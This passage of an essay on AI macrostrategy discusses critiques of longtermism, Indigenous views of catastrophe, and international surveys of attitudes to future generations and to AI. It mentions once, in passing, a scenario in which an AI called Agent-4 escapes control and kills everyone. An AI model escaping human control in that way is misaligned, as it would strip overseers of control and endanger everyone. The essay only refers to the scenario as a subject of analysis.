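Two researchers in the field, Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, criticised this way of defining the subject in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They call the outlook behind the definition the "techno-utopian approach" and identify three beliefs in it: transhumanism, total utilitarianism (which adds up wellbeing across everyone who ever lives) and strong longtermism. Strong longtermists, unlike other longtermists, think that in some situations people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future. Cremer and Kemp describe the approach as an ideal type, much as one can speak of capitalism although capitalist countries differ.

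Cremer and Kemp think few people hold all three beliefs. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and utilitarians are only some of these. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. These figures show that the views have been unusual among philosophers and that their supporters are an unusual group, but neither measures what the public thinks. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas if asked, and that an unpopular view may be correct. They worry about relying on a single view, especially now that governments and the United Nations listen to its supporters.

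Cremer and Kemp find Ord's definition more neutral than Bostrom's in theory, but less so in practice. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and then hold a long reflection on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell which risks threaten that potential until the reflection is done. They also ask why Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, since a person who cared most about freedom or equality might not. This example is weaker than it seems, because the Earth could not feed eight billion hunter-gatherers, and almost everyone would want to prevent a collapse that killed billions. The dispute is about how much worse the collapse would be if the survivors' descendants never farmed again.

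Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the field into four subjects:

| Subject | What researchers would ask |
|---|---|
| Extinction ethics | How bad would human extinction be, and why? |
| Existential ethics | Which forms of society are better or worse, now and in the far future? |
| Catastrophic risks | What could cause a global catastrophe, and how likely is it? |
| Extinction risks | What could lead to human extinction, and how likely is it? |

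They claim only that researchers could study the last two subjects without first agreeing about the ideal future, not that these subjects would be free of values. The division would also prevent people from confusing existential catastrophe with extinction, as journalists have often done when reporting Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century.

Applied to AI, the proposal would separate the question of whether Agent-4 could escape control and kill everyone, which concerns extinction risk, from the question of whether a world government controlled by the United States would be a good outcome, which belongs to existential ethics. *AI 2027* treats these questions together, but skill in forecasting AI gives no special authority on the second.

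Longtermists can answer part of this criticism. Ord argues that people with many moral views have reasons to prevent existential catastrophe, including duties between generations. Cremer and Kemp accept that these are reasons to prevent extinction, but deny that they support strong longtermism. Ord can also say that if humanity keeps many options open, it will be able to correct its mistakes. Cremer and Kemp reply that he wants to keep only the good options open, since he counts a permanent dystopia as a catastrophe, and that calling something a dystopia is already a moral judgement.

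That last example also shows the drawback of their proposal. Researchers who studied only extinction would not examine the possibility of a dictator whose loyal AI systems kept billions of people in misery forever, which most people would dread at least as much. Cremer and Kemp sensibly suggest starting with a list of the dystopias that most moral views condemn. This would bring back only the widely accepted part of the idea of lost potential.

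Newer work in the field fits their description less well. Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future separately for each moral view. In 2021 Cremer and Kemp complained that Ord recommended research on safe artificial general intelligence rather than delaying or stopping its development, but Lifland and colleagues now want an industry-wide pause. The preferred plan in *AI 2040* still ends in superintelligence, though, so the change is more about how fast to develop it than about whether to.

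Fear of catastrophe can also make extreme measures seem justified. Bostrom has discussed near-total surveillance as a way to stop anyone from using a civilisation-ending technology, and an authoritarian government could misuse such a system. In a later version of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) use the term "response risk" for the danger that a remedy will do more harm than good. People who have suffered under a government's emergency powers will probably take this danger more seriously than others.

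### Peoples who have already lost a world

In *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, the political theorists Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) examine popular books and articles about human extinction and global catastrophic risks, and ask whose world the writers expect to end. Their subtitle contrasts "white apocalyptic visions" with futures imagined by Black, Indigenous and other people of colour, many of whose ancestors had already seen their societies destroyed.

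The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte (2019) recounts in *Climate change an unprecedentedly old catastrophe* how the United States forced some Potawatomi to move about 1,000 miles from the Great Lakes to the Great Plains in the nineteenth century. They had to adapt quickly to an unfamiliar climate and ecosystem. Whyte concludes that Indigenous peoples in North America have been through at least one ecological catastrophe caused by humans.

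In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, Whyte argues that the Anishinaabe, a group of peoples that includes the Potawatomi, lost a system of government organised around the seasons. Authority passed between clans, villages, bands and other groups over the year as people followed the fish, game and plants. American settlers claimed the land, made laws that broke up this system and dismissed the leadership of women. Whyte speculates that Anishinaabe ancestors would see their descendants' present as dystopian science fiction, because a people that once governed itself now has so little power over its own affairs.

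Whyte also reports the view of Preston Hardison, a policy analyst for the Tulalip Tribes, that losing access to an important plant or animal can be comparable to its extinction. The species may thrive elsewhere, but the people can no longer gather it, teach their children about it or hold the ceremonies that need it. For this reason, *Our Ancestors’ Dystopia Now* (Whyte, 2016) describes Indigenous conservationists as concerned mainly with particular plants and animals that have long been part of a community's life.

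Whyte is writing about climate change and attributes these views to only some Indigenous people, but his objection to stories that move from present stability to future crisis also applies to much of macrostrategy. Ord's picture of humanity on a crumbling ledge suggests that catastrophe is still ahead for everyone, although some peoples have already suffered one. Whyte also complains of allies who cast themselves as saviors of Indigenous peoples. The happier ending of *AI 2027* gives people in poor countries much the same role, as people to be saved.

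Other scholars dispute how to use such arguments. *Apocalypse from below* places Mitchell and Chaudhury among writers who warn that apocalyptic thinking leads to authoritarian and discriminatory policies, but notes that some political theorists now defend such thinking. Chipato and Chandler (2023), in *After the end of the world?*, warn that people who imagine alternatives to modern life may overlook the violence and exclusion that modern societies still cause. For example, a strategist might admire Anishinaabe ideas about time but ignore present disputes over land.

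### Is it the same kind of loss?

Unlike human extinction, the end of a people's world may leave survivors. Whyte quotes the scholar Larry Gross, who writes that Native Americans saw their worlds end and survived the apocalypse. Survivors can remember what happened, rebuild some of what they lost and demand their land back, and Whyte's argument depends on their having done so.

Some peoples left no survivors, or none who knew their language and customs. Their loss was as permanent as human extinction would be, although the rest of humanity carried on. Menkiti regards remembered ancestors as persons, so on his view such a people's dead would also be lost.

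Either kind of loss can also occur without the other. Every member of a people could live on in comfort after its language, laws and land had gone. Someone who agreed with Chappell that only individuals ultimately matter would consider the harm to each member, and might find little to mourn. Conversely, humanity could die out because everyone freely decided not to have children, without anyone's world being taken away. A longtermist would consider this an immense loss. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Cremer and Kemp cite, would have much less to object to, because she thinks extinction is wrong for the suffering and trauma it could cause, not for the lives it would prevent.

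They are therefore different kinds of loss, but sudden extinction would involve both, since it would end every people's world at once. This makes it hard to use Whyte's history as a reason to worry less about extinction, because a people who have rebuilt after one catastrophe could lose what they rebuilt in the next. Whyte quotes the Inuit leader Sheila Watt-Cloutier, who calls climate change "yet another rapid assault on our way of life".

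The comparison is a bigger problem for the idea of lost potential. If humanity can lose its potential without dying out, so can the Potawatomi, and a strategist who cares about humanity's loss needs a reason to ignore theirs. Their smaller numbers might justify giving that loss less attention, but not leaving it out. Humanity survives in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, so a strategist who judged scenarios only by survival would have to call that ending a success, even if dozens of peoples lost the last of their power to govern themselves.

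### A survey in seven countries

Researchers in Japan have tested how widely people share a concern for survival. Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice*, surveyed 3,619 people in China, France, India, Japan, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States. Participants rated twelve principles about what people today owe to future generations, on a scale that the researchers scored from 0 (highly inappropriate) to 6 (very appropriate). Seven of the twelve were:

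| Principle | Average | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep nature and society clean for future people | 5.21 | Japan, 4.68 | South Africa, 5.51 |
| Avoid harming future people | 5.10 | Japan, 4.65 | UAE and South Africa, 5.46 |
| Do not let our actions end humanity and civilisation | 5.06 | Japan, 4.60 | South Africa, 5.27 |
| Develop what our ancestors left us and pass it on | 5.04 | Japan, 4.54 | UAE, 5.34 |
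| Manage nature and society for the authority that entrusted them to us | 4.87 | Japan, 4.17 | UAE, 5.29 |
| Maximise the total wellbeing of present and future people | 4.84 | Japan, 4.19 | India and UAE, 5.17 |
| Make future people as well off as we are | 4.71 | Japan, 3.97 | India, 5.06 |

Hiromitsu and colleagues sort the principles into two themes. "Survival justice" is about avoiding harm and preserving the conditions for life, and "distributive justice" is about sharing benefits and burdens fairly between generations. They call survival justice the core that people share across cultures. Its six principles had an average rating of 5.02, compared with 4.87 for the other six, and their ratings varied less between countries. Ratings of the statement about the end of humanity and civilisation varied least.

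This is good evidence that people in very different countries think the present generation must not cause extinction. It provides little evidence about their views on lost potential, because no participant had to decide whether a peaceful society without further technological progress would be a catastrophe.

The result also complicates Cremer and Kemp's claim that utilitarian ideas are unrepresentative. The utilitarian principle came tenth of twelve but scored 4.84, close to "appropriate". However, the same people also approved of equality, gratitude to ancestors and obedience to a higher authority, which a strict utilitarian would accept only as means to greater wellbeing. They seem to see total wellbeing as one of several things that matter.

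The division into two themes has much weaker support. The researchers first used factor analysis, which identifies answers that tend to rise and fall together. It gave no stable set of factors for the whole sample, mainly because people who liked one principle liked most of the others. Separate analyses by country and age group did produce two recurring factors, but the principles in each one varied. Among young Americans, for example, the principle about the end of humanity fell into the distributive group.

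The researchers then compared the seven countries' average answers and sorted the principles into groups by how they varied along one dimension of the resulting map. Altruism went into the distributive group with a correlation of −0.30, and community into the survival group with one of 0.30. With only seven countries, correlations of that size could easily arise by chance. The themes' ratings also differ only slightly. It would be safer to say that people approved of nearly all the principles, and approved of avoiding harm and extinction slightly more than most of the others.

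The participants were not typical of their countries either. All answered online, and about 92% of those in China, 88% in the UAE and 83% in India lived in cities. Only two people in the Chinese sample were 65 or older. The researchers adjusted for age and urban residence, but adjusting cannot show what people the survey hardly reached think. They also took the twelve principles from Western philosophy and moral psychology, so participants could judge a principle from another tradition only if it resembled one of these.

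One scenario concerned a ban on developing an advanced technology, "e.g., artificial intelligence or nuclear technology", that would benefit people now but harm people later. Participants had to imagine that their country was the only one in the world and pick the arguments for the ban that they found persuasive. About 36% chose avoiding harm to future people, 33% chose preventing the end of humanity and civilisation, and 30% chose passing on what ancestors had left. About 11% found no argument persuasive, ranging from 5% in India to 17% in the United States.

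These percentages do not show how many people would support banning AI. The researchers did not ask that, and their scenario included no rival country and left no doubt that the technology would do harm. A person could find an argument persuasive and still oppose the ban. In the scenario about a tax to limit climate change, many of those who found no argument persuasive had approved of the principles themselves, and they were far more likely than others to mention taxes when explaining their answer.

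### How far ahead people look

The survey had no question about how distant a generation could be before people stopped caring about it. Longtermists think the distance makes no moral difference. A much older idea, the seventh-generation principle, is that people should consider how each decision will affect the seventh generation to come. Writers often attribute it to the Great Law of the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, a confederacy of six nations in what is now the north-eastern United States and Canada.

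In *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship and increasing the temporal scope*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) ran five studies with 3,876 people to measure how far Americans agree with this principle. In one study, they defined a generation as everyone born in a 25-year period and asked how many future generations people should keep in mind when making collective decisions. Most participants were not fully impartial between nearer and more distant generations, and their average answer was about nine. A smaller group, who cared as much about people a million years from now as about people in a thousand years, averaged about 19. Both averages are rough because a few people gave very high numbers.

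In another study, participants placed the present generation and the next 50 in circles of moral concern, scored from 3 for the innermost to 0 for no concern. Among control-group participants who were not fully impartial, average concern first fell below 1 at the eighth generation. Law and colleagues present this as a striking match with the seventh-generation principle. But the eighth generation's average was 0.92, so concern was fading gradually, and a slightly different cut-off would have pointed to a different generation. The participants were all American and mostly white, so the study cannot show what Haudenosaunee people think.

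About a fifth of participants were fully impartial. That is somewhat encouraging for longtermists, but the study gives them little reason to assume that most Americans share their impartiality, let alone most people elsewhere.

In *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion*, Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) tested whether an argument could change this. Their experiment recruited about 5,600 people in Argentina, Australia, the Philippines, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Roughly half did an exercise adapted from MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. These participants imagined dropping a glass bottle on a forest path where a child would soon walk, and read that it should not matter whether the child cuts herself in a week or in a century. They then read three longtermist principles and wrote about what they could do for future people.

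Everyone then divided 100 points of moral concern among family and friends, strangers, nature and future generations. People who had not done the exercise gave future generations about ten points. Those who had done it gave future generations about one point more, and family, friends and acquaintances about two points fewer. The increase was statistically significant in three of the five countries.

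So a longtermist argument can make sense to people on several continents, but this one hardly changed their priorities. The experiment was in English, which probably favoured people with more exposure to English-language ideas. In the exercise, participants were also told that protecting future people was their moral responsibility just before they were asked how much they cared, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

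Among people who had not done the exercise, those in the Philippines and Argentina reported more concern for future generations than those in Australia and the United Kingdom. This comparison is uncertain because the researchers found only partial evidence that their main questionnaire measured the same thing in every country.

### Good ancestors and impartial strangers

MacAskill cites the Great Law in *What We Owe the Future* as evidence that concern for future people is older and more widespread than longtermism. He is right about that, but the Great Law's reasons for concern differ from longtermism's. The passage that Law, Syropoulos and colleagues quote from it calls for attention to future generations, "even those whose faces are yet beneath the surface of the ground", without giving a number of generations. It calls them the unborn of the future Nation, and so describes them as members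 of a nation that already exists. A longtermist would give the same weight to strangers with no connection to anyone now alive.

Whyte describes a related idea among the Anishinaabe, another Indigenous people. Their word *aanikoobijigan* means both ancestor and descendant. He says people can hold an imagined conversation with both, asking how to return their ancestors' gifts and how to become good ancestors themselves. On this view, duties to the future are partly a way of honouring the past. Outside Indigenous traditions, the eighteenth-century Irish politician Edmund Burke similarly called society a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn, and Ord quotes him in *The Precipice*.

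In the survey by Hiromitsu and colleagues, participants in all seven countries also rated passing on what they had inherited from their ancestors above maximising total wellbeing, though by a small margin. The statement they rated covered developing civilisation further as well as preserving it, so they may have been approving of progress as much as of gratitude.

Suppose a company wants to train an AI system that has a one per cent chance of killing everyone. A longtermist would object that getting the system sooner isn't worth a one per cent chance of losing an enormous future. Someone who hoped to be a good ancestor would object because the company would be risking what earlier generations handed down and later ones stand to inherit. Both could sign a treaty to stop the company without either having to persuade the other.

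Someone who wants to be a good ancestor and someone who wants to create as much wellbeing as possible might disagree about what to do once the danger had passed. The first can fulfil a duty to pass on land, a language and a livelihood in good condition, but the second never finishes, because there could always be more people or happier ones. A good ancestor would therefore have no obvious duty to fill other galaxies with people, even if Bostrom was right about how many people the starlight now going to waste could support.

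They could also disagree about replacing one population with another. If digital minds would live much happier lives than humans, a total utilitarian might accept a future in which they gradually replaced humanity. For someone whose duties are to the future members of a particular family or nation, this would leave nobody to inherit, unless people came to accept the new minds as descendants. "Making Kin with the Machines" might be more open to that than many longtermists would expect.

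They differ most over the past. Suppose the treaty frees a large sum of money, and a Potawatomi nation asks for some of it to buy back land around the Great Lakes. A longtermist would compare the request with other uses of the money and might decide that research on preventing pandemics would do more good. A person who thinks in terms of inheritance could agree that the research would do more good and still say that the government never had the right to weigh the land against other things.

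## What public hopes for AI can show

A longtermist and a Potawatomi nation could disagree about what people owe to the past and still want the same things from AI. Since 2025, pollsters have asked people in dozens of countries what they hope for and fear from AI. Researchers can use the answers to check whether people outside the West reject the futures that AI companies and strategists offer.

Most people do not seem to reject AI itself, and in many Asian and African countries people worry about it less than Americans do. It is harder to tell whether they endorse AI companies' plans, are making the best of what is available, or have adopted other people's hopes.

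### Concern and excitement in 25 countries

Some of the best samples come from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports nationally representative surveys of 28,333 adults in 24 countries and about 5,000 Americans. Participants said whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

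| | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Had heard a lot about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 22% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% | 18% |
| Kenya | 31% | 43% | 17% | 12% |
| Sweden | 31% | 45% | 22% | 46% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 51% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 17% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 36% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 14% |
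| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 21% |

Indians and Nigerians were much less likely than Americans to be mainly concerned, but only somewhat more likely to be mainly excited. Brazilians answered almost exactly as Americans did, and Indonesians were about as worried as Swedes. Of the 25 countries, only Israel and South Korea had more people who were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

Concern about AI can differ more by age than by nationality. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 or over were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 18% of those under 35 (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Concern and excitement about AI*). This gap is wider than the one between the United States and South Korea.

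Low concern may also partly reflect unfamiliarity. Fewer than half of Indians and Kenyans had heard even a little about AI, and about a quarter of Indians chose none of the three answers. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, warn that a question that is clear in one country may confuse people in another. Their company, Gallup, is working with Microsoft to ask about AI in more than 140 countries in 2026.

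Polling by Ipsos shows a clearer regional divide. In its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), people in Asia and Latin America are on average more likely to think that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, and to be excited about it. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, which uses Ipsos data from 2025, counts Southeast Asian countries among the world's most optimistic about AI.

That is hard to reconcile with the 14% of Indonesians who told Pew they were mainly excited, but Ipsos and Pew ask different questions of different people. Ipsos asks whether people agree with separate statements, so the same person can be both excited and nervous. It also interviews mostly online, which leaves out many poorer and rural people in Indonesia and Brazil. Pew interviewed people there face to face.

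Some answers that seem optimistic may show only that people expect AI to have large effects. More than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore told Ipsos that AI would profoundly change their lives within three to five years, but a profound change could be good or bad. Opinions also shift too quickly for a country's ancient traditions to explain the changes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that in many of the 30 countries Ipsos surveyed, more people thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks in 2025 than in 2022.

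These results are strong evidence against the claim that hope in technology is distinctively Western. They fit earlier surveys in which Angolans expected humanity to be better off in 1,000 years, and students from Nigeria to Japan preferred modernising aims to conventional ones. But they do not support the claim that the West is weary of technology while everyone else is eager for it. A critic could still argue that the hope began in the West and spread, which a poll of present opinion cannot test.

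### What people want AI to do

People mostly hope AI will improve their own lives and work. In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. The interviewer asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* explains that Claude then sorted each person's answers by what they most wanted. The largest group, 19%, wanted to do better work. Others wanted personal growth, help with organising their lives, more free time or financial independence. Only 9% mainly wanted AI to solve society-wide problems such as disease, poverty or climate change.

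Hopes differed by region, reflecting what people lack. Africans were more likely than average to want help starting a business, often because they could not get funding. An entrepreneur in Cameroon who had used AI to learn several professions at once called it "an equalizer". About 14% of people in Central Asia and 13% in South Asia mainly wanted to learn, compared with 8% worldwide, and many mentioned a shortage of teachers. East Asians were the most likely to want financial independence, which some connected with looking after their parents.

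Anthropic also rated each person's overall attitude toward AI. It was negative for 24% of participants in sub-Saharan Africa and 26% in Latin America and the Caribbean, compared with 36% in Western Europe. East Asia and North America were both at 34.5%, so here too attitudes did not divide between the West and everyone else.

All these people already used Claude, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their worries. The study is therefore good evidence of what Nigerian enthusiasts want AI for, but not of how many Nigerians welcome it. People with less experience of AI can see it differently. The United Nations Development Programme's *What do we learn when we listen to the Global Majority on AI?* describes people in Guinea with limited digital literacy who called using an AI assistant "talking to robots" and feared not knowing who might be controlling it.

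People can like AI tools and be hopeful about AI without trusting the companies that make it. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies public participation in decisions about technology, surveyed more than 6,000 people in 70 countries during 2025. Its *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 55% trusted AI chatbots but only about 34% trusted AI companies. While 53% expected AI to improve their community's well-being and 23% expected it to do harm, 55% expected good jobs to become scarcer.

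### Endorsement, adaptation and borrowed hopes

The simplest reading of these hopes is that people mean what they say. A Kenyan who hopes AI will improve schools wants better schools, knows what the present ones are like, and thinks AI would help. On this reading, a critic who says that technological futures are foreign to Kenyans is overlooking what Kenyans say they want.

The other reading is that people's circumstances have shaped what they want. The philosopher Jon Elster described one way this happens in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox that decides the grapes it cannot reach are sour. He called the fox's new attitude an adaptive preference, meaning a preference that changes, without the person noticing, to fit what they can get. He did not apply the term to people who deliberately train themselves to want less, as some Buddhists do.

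Amartya Sen worried that people who have long been poor or oppressed learn to expect little, and so report being satisfied. One of his examples was a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, although widows were generally more deprived. Allocating medical care based on these answers would have favored the men.

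Adaptation explains contentment better than excitement, because it leads people to want less, as the fox does, and the entrepreneur in Cameroon wants a great deal more. But it could explain why people welcome a particular substitute. A student in India told Anthropic that their professor teaches 60 people and won't take many questions, while AI will answer anything, even at 2 a.m. The student may think a chatbot is the best way to learn, or may have stopped imagining a professor with time to talk. Researchers writing on the South African technology site Stuff reported that nearly 80% of 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in ten African and South Asian countries expected AI to improve their education, but this doesn't show what they were comparing AI with.

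People can settle for something without adapting their preferences to it. The Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,041 people in 64 countries what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs. *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that 57% chose free public services and only 10% chose cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its money, 67% wanted it to send cash directly to people. The researchers suspect that people want public services but do not trust their governments to provide them. If so, they are settling for cash, and their preferences have not adapted, because they would still rather have public services.

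People who aren't deprived of anything may also have adopted their vision of the future from elsewhere. Inayatullah calls this a used future. A prosperous engineer in Jakarta, for example, could want an AI-driven economy because every conference she attends presents one as the future. Adaptation and borrowing need different tests, because adaptation would make her hopes depend on what she can get, while borrowing would make them depend on what she has heard.

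### How to tell the readings apart

Critics and executives of AI companies should say in advance which answers from the public would change their minds. If a critic takes Nigerians' enthusiasm as proof that companies have colonised their imagination, but would take hostility as proof that they had seen through the companies, the critic's theory explains nothing, because any answer would confirm it. The same is true of an executive who takes enthusiasm as consent and worry as ignorance.

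Most surveys cannot help, because they ask about AI alone or compare it with only one alternative, and the choice of alternative matters. In a 21-country survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) found that people preferred advancing AI to protecting the industries it affects. That choice may not have made sense to someone who wanted both new cures and to keep their job.

It would be better to offer people several complete futures. *Built on Shared Knowledge* comes closest to this. Participants compared two societies in which AI handles most tasks. In one, everybody has a guaranteed job with shorter hours and better conditions, and in the other, everybody has a guaranteed income and work is no longer central. Participants preferred the society with guaranteed jobs by 52% to 39%. The preference was clear in Africa, Asia, Europe and South America, but narrower in North America, at 47% to 41%.

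When people had a choice, many turned down something like the basic income that ends poverty in the happier version of *AI 2027*. This is some evidence that they were not just repeating the best-known proposals. Their reasons differed more than their choices did. Only 10% of Buddhist participants agreed that a guaranteed income would "breed laziness, corruption, and decadence", compared with 75% of participants in Indonesia. A pollster who recorded only the choice between jobs and income would have missed this difference in reasons.

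The sample was small for 64 countries and was recruited online, and two thirds of the participants were under 35. More importantly, AI does most of the work in both societies, so participants could not choose a future in which it does not.

An experiment could go further. Researchers in Kenya could describe three futures for schools and clinics: one that relies on AI tutors and AI doctors, one with many more human teachers and nurses, and one that combines the two. They could tell half the participants that the country could afford any of them, and the other half that it could afford only the first. Everyone would then say which future was best, regardless of cost. If 60% of both groups preferred the AI future, that would support the first reading. If 60% preferred it when told it was the only one Kenya could afford, but 30% did when told Kenya could afford any of the three, many people's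 preferences had probably adapted to what they thought was possible.

To test for borrowed hopes, the researchers could vary what people had heard. Some participants would first read and discuss futures written by other Kenyans. Others would read the same futures without learning who wrote them, because people might favour a local idea out of loyalty. If support for the AI future fell sharply in both groups, it had probably depended on a lack of alternatives. If support held up, a critic would have to accept that people can want something they first heard about from a foreign company.

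Pew's figures provide a weak version of this test, with mixed results. Within many countries, Poushter and colleagues found more excitement among people who had heard a lot about AI. Publicity could explain this, or these people may have used AI and found that it works. But people in richer countries have generally heard more about AI, and several of those countries are among the most worried.

Survey researchers can compare whole packages with a conjoint experiment, in which participants choose between options whose features vary at random, to estimate how much support each feature attracts. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used one with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. It compared ways of regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, including public or private control and national or international rules. The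 same design could show whether people care more about getting a good tutor, having a human one, or knowing that their own country controls the system. Ge and colleagues' finding that Chinese participants wanted connection with AI as well as control suggests that such details matter.

A conjoint experiment can test only the features its designers think of, so other people would have to write some of the futures it includes. The School of International Futures' *The future of AI in Africa* describes how four young researchers developed four scenarios for the continent, and its *Envisioning AI futures in Africa* adds that they held workshops online and in Dakar. Scenarios like these could be included in the experiment, though a project about AI in Africa is likely to attract people who already think AI matters.

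### Superintelligence is a different question

Hardly any of these surveys asked about the future that most concerns macrostrategists. Pew asked about AI "in daily life" and Ipsos about products and services. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, but some of those respondents may have been thinking of lost jobs and others of extinction. In Anthropic's interviews, where people could raise any worry, only 6.7% mentioned superintelligence, loss of control or human extinction, while 27% mentioned unreliable answers.

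Pollsters have asked directly about superintelligence mainly in the United States, where the answers are much less favorable to the companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, only 5% wanted the most advanced AI as quickly as possible, and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers could show it was safe. The institute campaigns for such limits, so its wording deserves some suspicion. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on 1,007 likely voters, found that most preferred measures to deploy AI safely over a ban or leaving companies alone. The two results do not necessarily conflict, since a person could want a pause until AI is safe and still oppose a permanent ban.

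Americans may also have adapted their hopes to what seems possible. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that a majority expected someone to develop superhuman AI. Some people may ask for regulation because prevention seems impossible, and they might answer differently if they thought a treaty could work.

If only 5% of Americans want superhuman AI quickly, it is misleading to call the race to build it a Western vision, because a much smaller group holds that vision. The hope for better schools and clinics is common in Lagos and Jakarta as well as London. Macrostrategists and AI companies cannot use that hope as evidence of support for superintelligence, let alone for settling other galaxies. None of these surveys included a question about settling other galaxies, and nobody asked the student in India, who wanted answers to questions at two in the morning, whether anyone should build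 a machine that could replace both students and professors.

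## Futures that macrostrategy leaves out

Pollsters can only ask people about futures that someone has described, and AI macrostrategists have described many more disasters than successes. After a workshop on life after AGI, one participant wrote in *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* that there was still "basically no plan or positive vision out there", and that the best plan so far seemed to be asking AI what to do and hoping property rights would hold.

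*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects existing hopeful visions. Two of Forethought's founders commented on drafts, so the post is a fair guide to what people in the field have considered.

### Five clusters and a gap

The post sorts the main visions into five clusters:

- **Abundance:** AI makes everyone so rich, and bargaining so cheap, that cooperation pays better than conflict.
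- **Liberal pluralism:** groups pursue their own ideas of a good life, and exit rights stop any of them from trapping people in its utopia.
- **Waypoints:** humanity puts off permanent choices and keeps its options open, as in viatopia or the long reflection.
- **Cosmic bargains:** humans accept a limited share of the universe from far more powerful AI systems in return for survival.
- **Preference extrapolation:** AI systems work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and help bring it about.

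People could combine these ideas, for example by ending a long reflection with a cosmic bargain. Shorter entries cover others, such as using biotechnology to end suffering, merging with AI, and dividing the cosmos so that people with modest hopes get Earth and people with enormous ones get distant galaxies.

One of the open questions listed near the end of the post is how to come up with positive visions from religious thought and non-Western philosophy, since the post's own visions come almost entirely from AI safety, effective altruism, rationalism and analytic philosophy. This is a frank admission, but "come up with" suggests that nobody has done it yet. A strategist who wanted Muslim ideas about AI would already have plenty to read. *A Thousand Minarets, A Million Parameters* counted 445 papers on AI and Islamic thought alone, with annual output rising from 36 in 2020 to 159 in 2025,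 although many of them may have little to do with the long-term future, because the search terms included "halal" and "Islamophobia".

### Dator's four kinds of future

Comparing the visions with a list made for another purpose can reveal gaps. Dator collected images of the future from government plans, science fiction, opinion polls and his own students, and found that nearly all belonged to one of four types (*Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, 2009).

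| Type | What happens | Place in AI macrostrategy |
|---|---|---|
| Continued growth | The economy keeps growing, and institutions exist to make it grow | Common in AI companies' essays, though strategists doubt it can last |
| Collapse | Society breaks down, or humanity dies out | Studied closely, nearly always as a disaster |
| Discipline | People organise life around something they value more than growth | Rare |
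| Transformation | Technology remakes humanity, and intelligence spreads into space | The main subject |

All five clusters assume a transformation. Even in the long reflection, humanity would hold back from settling the galaxies only until it had decided what to do with them. Hardly anyone in the field describes a society that has powerful technology within reach and permanently organises itself around something else.

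Dator's examples of what people might organise life around include *aloha*, love of the land, Christian charity, the *ummah* (the worldwide community of Muslims) and Juche, the state ideology of North Korea. A disciplined society can therefore be voluntary or enforced by shooting people who leave, and anybody who recommends this type of future has to say which kind they mean.

He also claims, without giving evidence, that all four types are equally likely in the long run. He leaves out "flat" images, in which nothing much changes, and the belief that the future is in God's hands. The scheme is therefore better as a checklist than as a forecast.

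Dator wants people to spend time in a future before judging it. In 2006 his colleagues used sounds, objects and actors to turn four large rooms into different versions of Hawaii in 2050. More than 500 residents spent 45 minutes in each of two rooms. In exercises like this, he asks participants to suspend disbelief and work out how to live well in that world. Strategists have seldom given that much attention to a future in which people want something other than transformation.

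### Islamic futures

Inayatullah's *Futures of the Ummah* bases its account of a good society on ten concepts that Muslim scientists chose at a seminar in Stockholm in 1981. They are unity, trusteeship, worship, knowledge and three pairs of opposites: praiseworthy and blameworthy, justice and tyranny, and public interest and waste. Economic growth is not on the list, but waste includes wasting the potential of people and communities, so a Muslim strategist could discuss lost potential without assuming that most of it lies in other galaxies.

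Muslims disagree about AI's part in such a society. Engels writes in *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Transhumanism in Islamic Thought* that jurists most commonly consider AI permissible in itself, because everything is permitted unless religious law forbids it, and think its morality depends mostly on how people use it. *The algorithm as an archivist* describes Muslim artists who use AI to preserve and remix Islamic traditions.

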